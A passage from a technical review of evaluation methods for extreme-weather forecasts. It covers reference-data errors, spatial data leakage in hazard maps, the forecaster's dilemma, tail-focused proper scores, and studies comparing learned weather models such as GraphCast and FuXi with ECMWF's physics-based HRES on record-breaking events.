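$$\begin{cases} (1-f)^2 - \dfrac{r_1}{D}\,(2f-1) & \text{if it does} \\ f^2 + \dfrac{r_0}{D}\,(2f-1) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_0$ is the chance that the reference shows an extreme that did not happen, $r_1$ is the chance that it omits one that did, and $D = 1 - r_0 - r_1$. In each line, the first term is the ordinary score. The second term raises the penalty for forecasts on the wrong side of 50% and lowers it for those on the right side, because random errors in a reference make good and bad forecasts harder to tell apart.

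To estimate $r_0$ and $r_1$, they treated one dataset as the truth and counted how often the other disagreed with it, separately for each month and each of ten ranges of forecast probability. They then swapped the datasets. After correction, the learned ensembles performed better whichever dataset was treated as the truth. This is weaker evidence than the station check because the method treats the disagreements as random, whereas many of them recur in the same mountains and along the same coasts. The estimates also become unreliable when $D$ falls below 0.05, as it can for the rarest events.

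### Why ERA5 understates cyclone intensity

The strongest winds in a tropical cyclone blow in a ring around the eye, often only tens of kilometres across. The ERA5 reanalysis has 31 km grid cells, which average these winds with the weaker winds on either side, and a model needs several cells to represent a ring properly. Few instruments take readings inside the storm, and quality checks may reject a reading or give it little weight if it differs greatly from the short forecast used to build the reanalysis. As a result, ERA5 tends to show strong cyclones with winds that are too weak and central pressures that are too high.

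Scoring an ERA5-trained model against ERA5 rewards it for reproducing these weak cyclones. Scoring it against best-track records reveals that they are too weak. According to Messori and colleagues, whether learned or physics-based models forecast cyclone intensity better can depend on whether they are scored against ERA5 or best-track data. Against best-track data, FuXi forecast intensity less accurately than HRES. Best-track values are also estimates, and where no aircraft measured the storm, analysts infer its strength largely from cloud patterns in satellite images. But these values are not smoothed by a coarse grid.

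### Splitting data by year, region and event

Even with an accurate reference, a test can mislead if the model was trained on the test cases or near copies of them, a problem called data leakage. To prevent it, developers hold back a test set that differs from the training data in the same way as the data the model will later be used on.

Developers of weather forecasters usually hold back whole years for testing. Biegert and colleagues tested on 2022 because none of their learned models had used it in either the main training or the later fine-tuning. ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2, for example, learned from data up to 2024, so 2022 could not be used to test it. However, splitting by year keeps the same locations in the training and test data. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026) describes a fire-occurrence model trained on 2021 and tested on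 2022–2024. Its inputs include terrain and other fixed features, so it could score well partly by learning where fires usually burn. This helps predict next summer's fires in the same area, but a good score would be little evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

Hazard maps for use in new areas need training and test data split by region. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) describes flood and landslide models trained in selected regions and tested on samples from outside them. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026), which covers flash floods in the Indian Himalayas, groups 460 small watersheds into five compact blocks and holds out one block at a time for testing.

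Long-lasting events need a split by event. According to *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of wildfire smoke in California, a simple split by date can put the early days of a fire in the training data and its later days in the test data. The two sets then share weather, a smoke source and a monitoring site. The paper's remedy is to keep all the data from one fire at one site together.

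### How random splits inflate the scores of hazard maps

Many flood, landslide and wildfire maps come from models tested by random cross-validation. The developer divides the mapped points at random into, say, five groups, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing. But neighbouring points share the same slope, vegetation and often the same flood or fire. A flexible model can therefore predict a test point correctly from nearby training points without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

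In *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) measured the inflation directly. They predicted which of 9,883 inspected residential buildings the January 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles destroyed. They trained the same models twice, once with the buildings grouped at random and once with all the buildings in each 1 km square kept in the same group. The software paper *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021) contains a similar comparison for landslides. In *Probabilistic Wildfire Susceptibility from Remote Sensing Using Random Forests and SHAP*, Cheerala, Chirukuri and colleagues (2025) mapped fire risk in California and tested their approach by training it on coastal and northern districts and applying it to inland, Sierra and central ones.

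The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | AUC, areas mixed | AUC, areas separated |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades Fire, boosted decision trees | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Palisades Fire, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Landslides | 0.76 | 0.64 |
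| California fires, forest | 0.997 | 0.62 |
| California fires, grassland | 0.996 | 0.54 |

The Palisades figures give the cleanest measurement of the split's effect, because nothing else changed. The boosted trees lost 0.17 and the simpler logistic regression only 0.04, which left the two models level. *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance* (Kumar, Walton and colleagues) likewise found that the effect on landslide maps was generally larger for complex models. A random split can therefore lead a developer to choose a complex model that has no real advantage. The Palisades boosted trees were also overconfident in new areas, while the logistic regression's probabilities were about right on average.

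The drop for the California fire maps is larger, but some of it may reflect real differences between the districts. Another score in that study, the area under the precision–recall curve, obscured the drop. It summarises how many flagged places really burned, and it stayed at about 0.82 in the new districts. Random guessing would score about 0.74 for forest and 0.81 for grassland, because those were the shares of test points that were fires. For grassland, then, the model had learned almost nothing that transferred. Cheerala and colleagues nonetheless explain its predictions by surface temperature, elevation and vegetation health, and recommend priority districts for fire management.

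Separating areas is only a partial fix, partly because the size of the blocks matters. With 500 m squares, the AUC for the Palisades Fire rose to 0.81 because more of the test buildings had training buildings nearby. Test blocks can also touch training blocks. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026), a study of satellite data for mapping burned land, used 5 km blocks, but the closest test pixel could still be 22–45 m from a training pixel. All the Palisades blocks also come from one fire, so even the lower score doesn't measure how well the model would perform on another fire.

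Separating test data from training data can also make a model look worse than it is. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports simulations in which spatial cross-validation greatly overstated the error of a map when the training points were spread evenly across it. Every place on such a map is close to a training point, so a test on distant blocks is harder than the real task. Random splits understated the error when the points were clustered, as records of floods and fires usually are. Test points should therefore be as far from the training points as the places where people will use the model are.

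### Choosing "no event" samples

A list of floods or fires records only where events happened, so the developer has to add places where none did. Cheerala and colleagues generated random points, aiming for as many as there were fires. If such points often land on places that could hardly burn, the two classes become easy to tell apart and the AUC rises. Some developers keep the random points a set distance from known events to avoid mislabelling, but this also removes the borderline cases that a planner most needs help with.

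The proportion of samples also changes what the model's output means. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of burned and unburned points, and it gives a location a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one location in 1,000 really burns each season, the odds have to be multiplied by 1/999:

$$4 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.004$$

The actual probability is about 0.4%. The ranking of locations is still valid, but anyone who reads the map's values as probabilities will overestimate the risk by a factor of 200.

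Missing data can also reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. After the Palisades Fire, inspectors recorded building features such as the type of eaves. They listed the eaves as unknown for 69.2% of destroyed buildings but only 0.3% of undamaged ones, so a model could have identified destroyed buildings from the "unknown" entries. Farajpoor and Narimani left these features out and used a 2024 map of vegetation fuels, because later editions might show the burn scar.

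### What incomplete inventories do

Hazard inventories leave out many events. People report floods where there are roads and houses, and a satellite that passes a few times a day misses fires that are brief, small or under cloud. The usual method labels these missing events as "no event". If an inventory contains 40% of real floods, a perfect model that flags 100 flooded places will appear to have raised 60 false alarms. A model trained on the same inventory will give probabilities that are only 40% of the true values.

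If events are missing at random, the model may still rank places correctly. More often, events are missing where few people live or access is poor, so the model partly learns where people report floods and rates remote valleys as safe. Splitting the data by region may not reveal this, because the test data can have the same gaps. Farajpoor and Narimani handled the problem by treating uninspected buildings as unknown. Their map of the area contained 28,302 buildings, but inspectors had classified only about 12,000 structures. Counting the rest as undamaged would have more than doubled the sample by adding labels nobody had checked.

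## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Testers can rank the same models differently if they choose different scores, even when they agree on the reference data and the list of extreme events. Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts estimate different things. Some models output an average of the possible outcomes, others output one possible outcome, and ensembles describe the range of outcomes.

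### Why squared-error training mutes extremes

Developers train many deterministic forecasters to minimise squared error. Suppose the atmosphere could develop in several ways from its present state, so that the temperature $Y$ three days from now is uncertain. The expected squared error of a single forecast $x$ is

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the first term, the spread of the possible outcomes. The second term is zero only if $x$ is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes given the information available at the start of the forecast. Training on absolute error leads to the median instead.

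Suppose the record high at a place is 40 °C. There is a 30% chance of a hot desert wind, which would bring 43 °C, and a 70% chance of 36 °C without it. The conditional mean, 38.1 °C, is the best possible forecast by squared error, but that temperature will not occur, and a user would not guess from it that a record is possible.

The muting gets worse as the weather becomes harder to predict. If temperatures follow a bell curve and an ideal mean forecast explains 75% of their variance, the weather exceeds its 99th percentile on 1% of days, but the forecast exceeds that level on only 0.36%. If the forecast explains 50% of the variance, it does so on only 0.05% of days. Some real models show a similar decline. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how often each model forecast a wind record over land in 2020. FuXi's count fell from 1,096 in two-day forecasts to 38 in ten-day forecasts, while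 HRES's stayed between 4,400 and 4,700. Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly, so averaging does not explain every model's results.

HRES keeps its extremes because it is a single physics-based run, which follows one possible course of the weather. An ideal run of this kind would produce extremes as often as the real atmosphere does, but not always at the right place and time. Its expected squared error would be $2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, twice that of the ideal mean. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that comparing HRES with a deterministic learned model confuses the type of forecast with its quality. When heat records were broken in 2022, HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases. They say this is because a single run does not shrink towards the mean.

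### The double penalty for a misplaced storm

When a storm's location is uncertain, squared error can favor a forecast that leaves the storm out. For example, a storm might bring winds of 30 m/s to one grid cell while the next cell has 10 m/s. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell is 20 m/s too low in one cell and 20 m/s too high in the other, so its squared errors add up to 800. For a forecast of 10 m/s in both cells, they add up to only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

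If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two cells, with winds of 30 m/s in the cell it hits and 10 m/s in the other, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 m/s in both. Its total squared error is 200 wherever the storm goes, while a forecast that picks one cell averages 400. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to spread the storm over its possible positions, and its forecast loses the peak wind. An ensemble can avoid this problem by keeping a full-strength storm in every member and varying its position.

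### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring forecasts of extremes only on the days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration and makes good forecasts look bad.

Let $X$ be a forecast of the anomaly, the departure from normal, and let the outcome be $Y = X + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of the forecast. Both $X$ and $e$ follow bell curves centred on zero. This is an ideal mean forecast, because whenever it is 3 °C the outcomes average 3 °C. Now start from the outcome and ask what the forecast had been. For bell curves, the average forecast before an outcome $y$ is

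$$E[X \mid Y = y] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\,y = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\,y$$

The covariance equals $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ because the error is independent of the forecast. If the forecast explains 75% of the variance, the ratio is 0.75. The average forecast is therefore 3 °C when the observed anomaly is 4 °C, and 6 °C when it is 8 °C. The shortfall doubles from 1 °C to 2 °C even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Very hot days tend to be days when the forecast was high and the temperature happened to exceed it, so a tester who selects hot days also selects days when the forecast was too low.

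Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a version of this result that does not assume normal distributions. The mean of the outcomes above a threshold is higher than the mean of all possible outcomes, and it never falls as the threshold rises. The proof applies to a fixed state of knowledge and assumes that the same dataset is used to select the events and measure the errors. Real tests pool many places and dates, so their curves may not be this regular.

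Underprediction that grows with the strength of the event therefore cannot show by itself whether a model fails to extrapolate, although Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had interpreted it as such a failure. A model that does fail, because it can never forecast an anomaly above 3 °C, would also show this pattern. Lerch and colleagues point out that a tester can safely group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. When an ideal model forecasts 3 °C, the outcomes average 3 °C. If a model could not forecast more than 3 °C, its forecasts of 3 °C would include days when it should have forecast more, so the outcomes would average more than 3 °C.

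In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Lerch and colleagues compared a perfect forecast with two poor ones. The perfect forecast explained only a third of the variance in outcomes. One of the poor forecasts, the "extremist", was always higher than the perfect forecast by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
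|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extremes. Scoring full probability distributions produced the same reversal. The reversal disappears when the weather is highly predictable, so it should be weaker for one-day forecasts than for ten-day forecasts. Keeping all the cases but reporting results separately for extreme and ordinary outcomes does not solve the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that this sorting is enough to bias the evaluation.

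### The Brier score and the CRPS

Proper scores remove the incentive to exaggerate, because their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score from the station comparison is the usual choice for a yes-or-no event such as a broken record:

$$\text{BS} = (p - o)^2$$

The Brier score of a single forecast is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$, so the score rewards honest probabilities. It does not measure severity, so a record broken by 0.1 °C counts the same as one broken by 5 °C.

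Brier scores are also hard to interpret for rare events. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores 0.0100 on average, and one who always gives the correct 1% scores 0.0099. Testers therefore usually report a skill score, $1 - S_{\text{model}}/S_{\text{reference}}$, which is positive when the model beats a reference forecast. The frequency of past events is a common reference, but it assigns zero probability to a record-breaking event. Van Velthoven and colleagues use the IFS ensemble instead. They warn that a learned model's skill score can then rise with the severity of the event simply because the IFS ensemble gets worse.

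The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, so the score is the average distance from the ensemble members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. The score has the same units as the forecast, such as °C, and for a deterministic forecast it equals the absolute error. Because a small ensemble gives a less precise estimate of its own distribution, testers often use "fair" versions of both scores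 that correct for the number of members.

A forecast gets a better CRPS when it is narrow and centred near the observed value. But most days have ordinary weather, so a good average score can hide poor forecasts of extremes.

### Focusing a proper score on the tail

The CRPS is no longer proper if it is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that is large when the outcome is extreme. Lerch and colleagues show that if the true probability density is $g$, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$. If the weight is 1 for records and 0 for everything else, the forecaster does best by forecasting a record with certainty every day.

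The threshold-weighted CRPS solves this by restricting the thresholds in the integral while still including every day:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F,y) = \int_t^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Equivalently, one can raise every forecast value and outcome below $t$ to $t$ and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist forecast scored 0.575.

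Consider a forecast that follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. It gives an 84% chance of a record. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\int_{40}^{43} F(z)^2\,dz + \int_{43}^{\infty} (1-F(z))^2\,dz \approx 1.45$$

If it reaches only 38 °C, there is no record and the score is

$$\int_{40}^{\infty} (1-F(z))^2\,dz \approx 0.60$$

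The other scores treat the two outcomes differently:

| Score | Outcome 43 °C | Outcome 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for a record | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| CRPS | 1.45 °C | 2.44 °C |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.45 °C | 0.60 °C |

The Brier score is almost perfect for an outcome of 43 °C because the forecast gave a record a high probability and one occurred. Both versions of the CRPS also penalise the forecast for underestimating the temperature. For an outcome of 38 °C, the threshold-weighted version penalises only the probability that the forecast put above 40 °C. It would give the same 0.60 °C for an outcome of 39.9 °C or 25 °C, so testers also need the ordinary CRPS to judge the rest of the distribution.

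The threshold-weighted CRPS also averages over days with and without a record, so a model can improve its score by forecasting a lower probability of a record on days without one, even if its forecasts of actual records get no better. Van Velthoven and colleagues check for this by adding up the contributions from record and non-record cases separately. The score also falls as the threshold rises, because less of the distribution counts, so a lower score at a higher threshold is not evidence of a better forecast.

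Scores that focus on the tail make it harder to tell forecasts apart. In the simulation above, always forecasting the long-term distribution scored 0.019, barely worse than the perfect forecast. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often different scores distinguished a bell curve from a distribution with heavier tails when only about five observations fell in the tail. Far into the tail, the unweighted logarithmic score, which depends on the probability density a forecast gave to the actual outcome, did much better than the tail-focused scores. The test favoured the logarithmic score because one of the two candidate distributions was exactly right.

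### Scores for deterministic forecasts

Many published tests involve deterministic models and therefore use versions of squared error. The outcome-weighted squared error averages only the cases in which the outcome exceeded the threshold $t$:

$$\text{owMSE} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i > t\}\,(x_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i > t\}}$$

Mean squared error calculated only over the extremes that occurred describes how far forecasts were from those events. But the forecast that minimises it is $E[Y \mid Y > t]$, the average outcome given that an extreme happens (the outcome $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$), regardless of how likely an extreme is. Exaggerated forecasts can therefore improve the score, and false alarms are not counted because cases without an extreme are left out.

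The threshold-weighted squared error includes all cases. Biegert and colleagues write the contribution of one case as

$$\begin{cases} (x-y)^2 & \text{hit: both above } t \\ (y-t)^2 & \text{miss: only the outcome above } t \\ (x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y) & \text{false alarm: only the forecast above } t \\ 0 & \text{neither above } t \end{cases}$$

The conditional mean still minimises the expected value of this score, so the score does not reward exaggerated forecasts. If the mean is below the threshold, every other forecast at or below the threshold is equally good. The score therefore does not show how close the forecast was to the threshold when it missed an extreme.

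The place with a 30% chance of 43 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C shows how far these two scores can disagree. The record is 40 °C. One model always forecasts the mean, 38.1 °C, and another always forecasts 43 °C. The table gives both models' average scores in °C².

| Score | Forecast of 38.1 °C | Forecast of 43 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| Outcome-weighted squared error | 24.0 | 0 |
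| Threshold-weighted squared error | 2.7 | 23.1 |

Neither model's forecasts distinguish hot days from other days, yet each model wins by a wide margin under one of the tail-focused scores. Biegert and colleagues show that the threshold-weighted score penalises false alarms more than misses. With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C before an outcome of 42 °C receives a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C before an outcome of 38 °C receives a penalty of 12. This factor of three comes from the mathematics of the mean, not from the practical consequences of a false alarm. They argue that the threshold-weighted score favours models trained on squared error, much as the outcome-weighted score favours HRES.

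Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, take a different approach and recalibrate all the models before scoring them. For each place and forecast length, they collect the pairs of forecasts $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$. They then replace each forecast with a probability distribution $\hat F_i$, choosing the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS under one rule: a higher forecast must never lead to a distribution with lower values. The method is called isotonic distributional regression, and the resulting score is the potential CRPS:

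$$\text{PCRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CRPS}(\hat F_i, y_i)$$

Using the threshold-weighted CRPS in the same formula gives a version for extremes.

The potential CRPS measures how well a model ranks days from coolest to hottest. It doesn't detect errors in the size of the forecasts, because halving every anomaly leaves the order, and therefore the score, unchanged. This makes it a fair way to compare the information in a mean forecast, whose anomalies are too small, with that in a single physics-based run. But someone who reads the raw mean forecast still gets anomalies that are too small.

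The recalibration is also fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, so it can never score worse than the long-term distribution of those outcomes. It assigns probability only to values that occurred in the test period, including any new records set then. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a forecasting centre would need to test the recalibration on separate data before counting on the same gains for future records.

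Ordinary squared error can be split in a way that separates the information in a forecast from errors in its size:

$$E[(X-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E\big[(X - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

The first term is the variability of the weather. The second, discrimination, measures how much the average outcome changes with the forecast. The third, miscalibration, measures how far the forecasts are from the average outcome that follows them. For the ideal forecast that explains 75% of a variance of 1, the sum is $1 - 0.75 + 0 = 0.25$. Halving the forecast's anomalies leaves discrimination at 0.75 but adds 0.19 of miscalibration.

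### Tail calibration

A forecast can score well because it is informative and still give misleading probabilities of extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks, one for how often extremes occur and one for how severe they are. The first is the occurrence ratio:

$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{E[1 - F(t)]}$$

A tester divides the number of observed exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities. If the probabilities add up to 20 records and 30 occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the model forecasts records too rarely. Wessel and colleagues also put observations in the numerator. Van Velthoven and colleagues invert the ratio, so 1.5 in their results means that a model forecasts records too often.

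The check on severity uses only the cases in which the threshold was exceeded. For each one, the tester calculates the conditional probability integral transform:

$$Z = \frac{F(Y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

$Z$ is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. It is near 0 for an outcome just over the threshold and near 1 for one at the far end of the forecast's tail. In the worked case above, an outcome of 43 °C has a $Z$ of 0.97, so the forecast gave only a 3% chance that a record, if set, would be hotter still. One such case is no cause for concern, but over many cases the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% above 0.9. If many more are near 1, the forecasts underestimate how severe extremes become. When no ensemble member is above the threshold, the forecast has no tail to measure against, and Allen and colleagues set $Z$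 to 1.

Wessel and colleagues summarise the unevenness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, across all levels, between the share of $Z$ values below a level and the share expected there. It is ideally zero. With 28 cases, a gap of up to about 0.25 could arise by chance even if the cases were independent, so the check provides little information about the rarest events in a single year.

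An occurrence ratio of one does not guarantee accurate forecasts, because errors can cancel. If one valley has a 20% chance of flooding and another has none, a model that swaps the two gets both forecasts wrong, but its probabilities still add up to the correct total. Allen and colleagues construct a case in which the ratio is exactly one at every threshold, but the forecast's estimate of severity is unrelated to the actual conditions. The largest outcomes come mostly from conditions that favour extremes, which the forecast does not account for, so almost all the $Z$ values end up near 1 as the threshold rises.

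A model can also be exactly right about how strong extremes are once they occur while making every extreme ten times too likely. It can pass both the severity and frequency checks if its errors cancel, for example when its forecasts are too high on half of the days and too low on the rest. A stricter test applies these checks separately to cases with similar forecasts, but this requires far more extremes than a typical test year contains.

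### What scoring functions cannot assess

Some properties of the tail cannot be tested with any average score. Squared error can test an estimate of the mean because it is lowest, on average, only when the forecaster reports the true mean. Absolute error does the same for the median of a continuous distribution, and similar scores exist for other percentiles. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no such score exists for the upper limit of a distribution or for its shape parameter $\xi$.

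Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem. They also proved that, for any proper score, there are forecasts with the wrong tail whose expected score is as close to the best possible as one likes. The proof mixes a small share $\lambda$ of a heavy-tailed distribution $H$ into the true distribution $G$. For the CRPS, the cost of this error is

$$\lambda^2 \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(H(z) - G(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

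As $\lambda$ shrinks, the cost goes to zero. But far enough out, even the smallest share of $H$ determines how the tail behaves.

Suppose the yearly maxima at the rainfall station from the section on extreme value theory truly have a shape of 0 and a 1,000-year level of 154 mm. A forecast of the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 10.4 mm. A forecast with a shape of 0.2 puts the 1,000-year level at 274 mm, but its expected CRPS is only 10.5 mm. Mixing just 1% of that forecast into the true distribution raises the expected CRPS by about 0.00001 mm, but overstates the probability of a day with more than 274 mm by a factor of about 30. The threshold-weighted CRPS has the same weakness, because the theorem covers all proper scores. Allen and colleagues showed that using a set of scores does not solve the problem.

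The theorem means that a good average score cannot show that a model has the right upper limit for temperature or the right tail shape for rainfall. With enough cases, scores can still test a forecast probability of exceeding a fixed level, or a forecast of a high percentile. Brehmer and Strokorb add that practitioners often need only quantities like these, and use the tail shape as a step towards estimating them. At the rainfall station, the Brier score could test the forecast chance of a day with more than 100 mm if such days occurred in enough years, but no score could confirm an estimate of the most rain that could ever fall there in a day.

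## How AI and physics-based models compare on record-breaking weather

Much of the disagreement about learned models and record-breaking weather comes from these choices of score and reference data. The disagreement began in August 2025, when Zhang, Fischer and colleagues posted *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They published a revised version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, in *Science Advances* in April 2026. Four more studies followed between June and October 2026. Zhongwei Zhang, the original paper's lead author, co-wrote one of them.

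| Study | Test year | Forecasts compared | Main reference | Result on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, April | 2020, with a check on 2018 | Deterministic | Each model's own | HRES better |
| Biegert and colleagues, June | 2020 | Deterministic, recalibrated | ERA5 | Learned models mostly better |
| Biegert and colleagues, October | 2022 | Deterministic | HRES-fc0 | Depends on the score |
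| Wessel and colleagues, October | 2022 | Ensembles, heat only | HRES-fc0 | Learned models better |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues, October | 2022 | Ensembles | ERA5 | Learned models better on heat and cold, mixed on wind |

### The 2020 test that HRES won

Zhang and colleagues counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. On a quarter-degree grid, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi using root-mean-square error.

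Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models forecast wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking weather, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every forecast length. Its lead was widest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

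HRES also outperformed the AI models in 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when the analysis kept only the largest exceedance per month in each grid cell. It did so again when the analysis took records from a 31-day window around each date, which left 90,471 heat records. These checks make it unlikely that one season or a few long heatwaves produced the result. The main objection remains that selecting cases by their outcome favours forecasts of extreme values and makes even an ideal mean forecast look capped. Even HRES slightly underpredicted heat and wind records, as expected from this kind of selection.

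Aware of the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues warned against relying on this error measure alone, so they also compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) with recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their standard deviation, so that a model with muted forecasts could reach the record threshold as often as one with more extreme forecasts. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record. This comparison is better evidence than the errors on observed records because it counts false alarms and is much less affected by muting. However, it scored each model against its own reference, and the HRES reference comes from the same forecasting system as HRES.

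Another check, which used HRES-fc0 for every model, compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on 170,136 heat, 109,155 cold and 338,235 wind records. HRES again performed better, even though operational GraphCast had been trained on HRES-fc0 data for 2016–2021, which include the test year and should have helped it. However, this check also selected cases by their outcome.

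Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to how the models work. In their view, a network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns, whereas the equations in a physics-based model apply the same way beyond a historical record. They expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because developers train them on the same ERA5 data. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quotes co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable". However, the team had tested only deterministic models, and Physics World reported in June 2026 that the team had begun testing probabilistic ones.

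### Recalibrating the forecasts first

In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues tested how much information about extremes the same four models' forecasts contain, leaving aside whether the raw values are too mild. They recalibrated every model's forecasts with the method behind the potential CRPS and scored only the part of the distribution beyond the record. The test used 702 forecast start times in 2020, a coarse global 1.5-degree grid, and ERA5 as the reference. Records came from 1979–2019. There were 28,490 heat, 3,500 cold, 7,320 wind and 14,417 daily rainfall records, as well as records for high and low air pressure.

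GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record and at every forecast length. Its lead was especially large for rainfall in short forecasts. FuXi also did well in most comparisons. Biegert and colleagues found broadly similar results when they evaluated the forecasts against the operational analysis, for the models and variables they could include.

Both this result and Zhang's can be correct, because Zhang's errors measure the forecasts as issued, while the potential CRPS measures how useful they could be to someone who knows what has followed similar forecasts in the past. Suppose GraphCast never forecasts more than 38 °C at a station with a record of 40 °C, but the record is often broken when it forecasts 38 °C and hardly ever when it forecasts less. Someone who took the forecasts literally would miss every record, but a forecaster who knew this history would treat a forecast of 38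 °C as a warning.

It is less clear how much of this potential a forecasting centre could achieve, because the recalibration used the same outcomes as the scoring. Biegert and colleagues tested this by fitting the recalibration to data from 2018–2019 and applying it to the 2020 forecasts of Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking of the two models mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. But the forecasts generally fell further short of the ideal recalibration at more extreme thresholds, where a centre would have the fewest past cases to learn from. The coarse grid may also have removed some local detail from HRES.

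### One design, several scores

In their October study, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, kept the design of Zhang's test, with the same grid, land area and record period, but used a different score. They compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora at 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same analyses, and HRES-fc0 was the reference for all of them.

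The table pools forecasts made one to ten days ahead. The miss rate is the share of actual records that the model failed to forecast, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of the records it forecast that did not occur. Frequency bias is the number of records the model forecast divided by the number that occurred.

| Record | Model | Miss rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
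| Heat | HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 48.7% | 45.7% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94.5% | 42.6% | 0.10 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 69.7% | 37.1% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62.3% | 62.1% | 0.99 |
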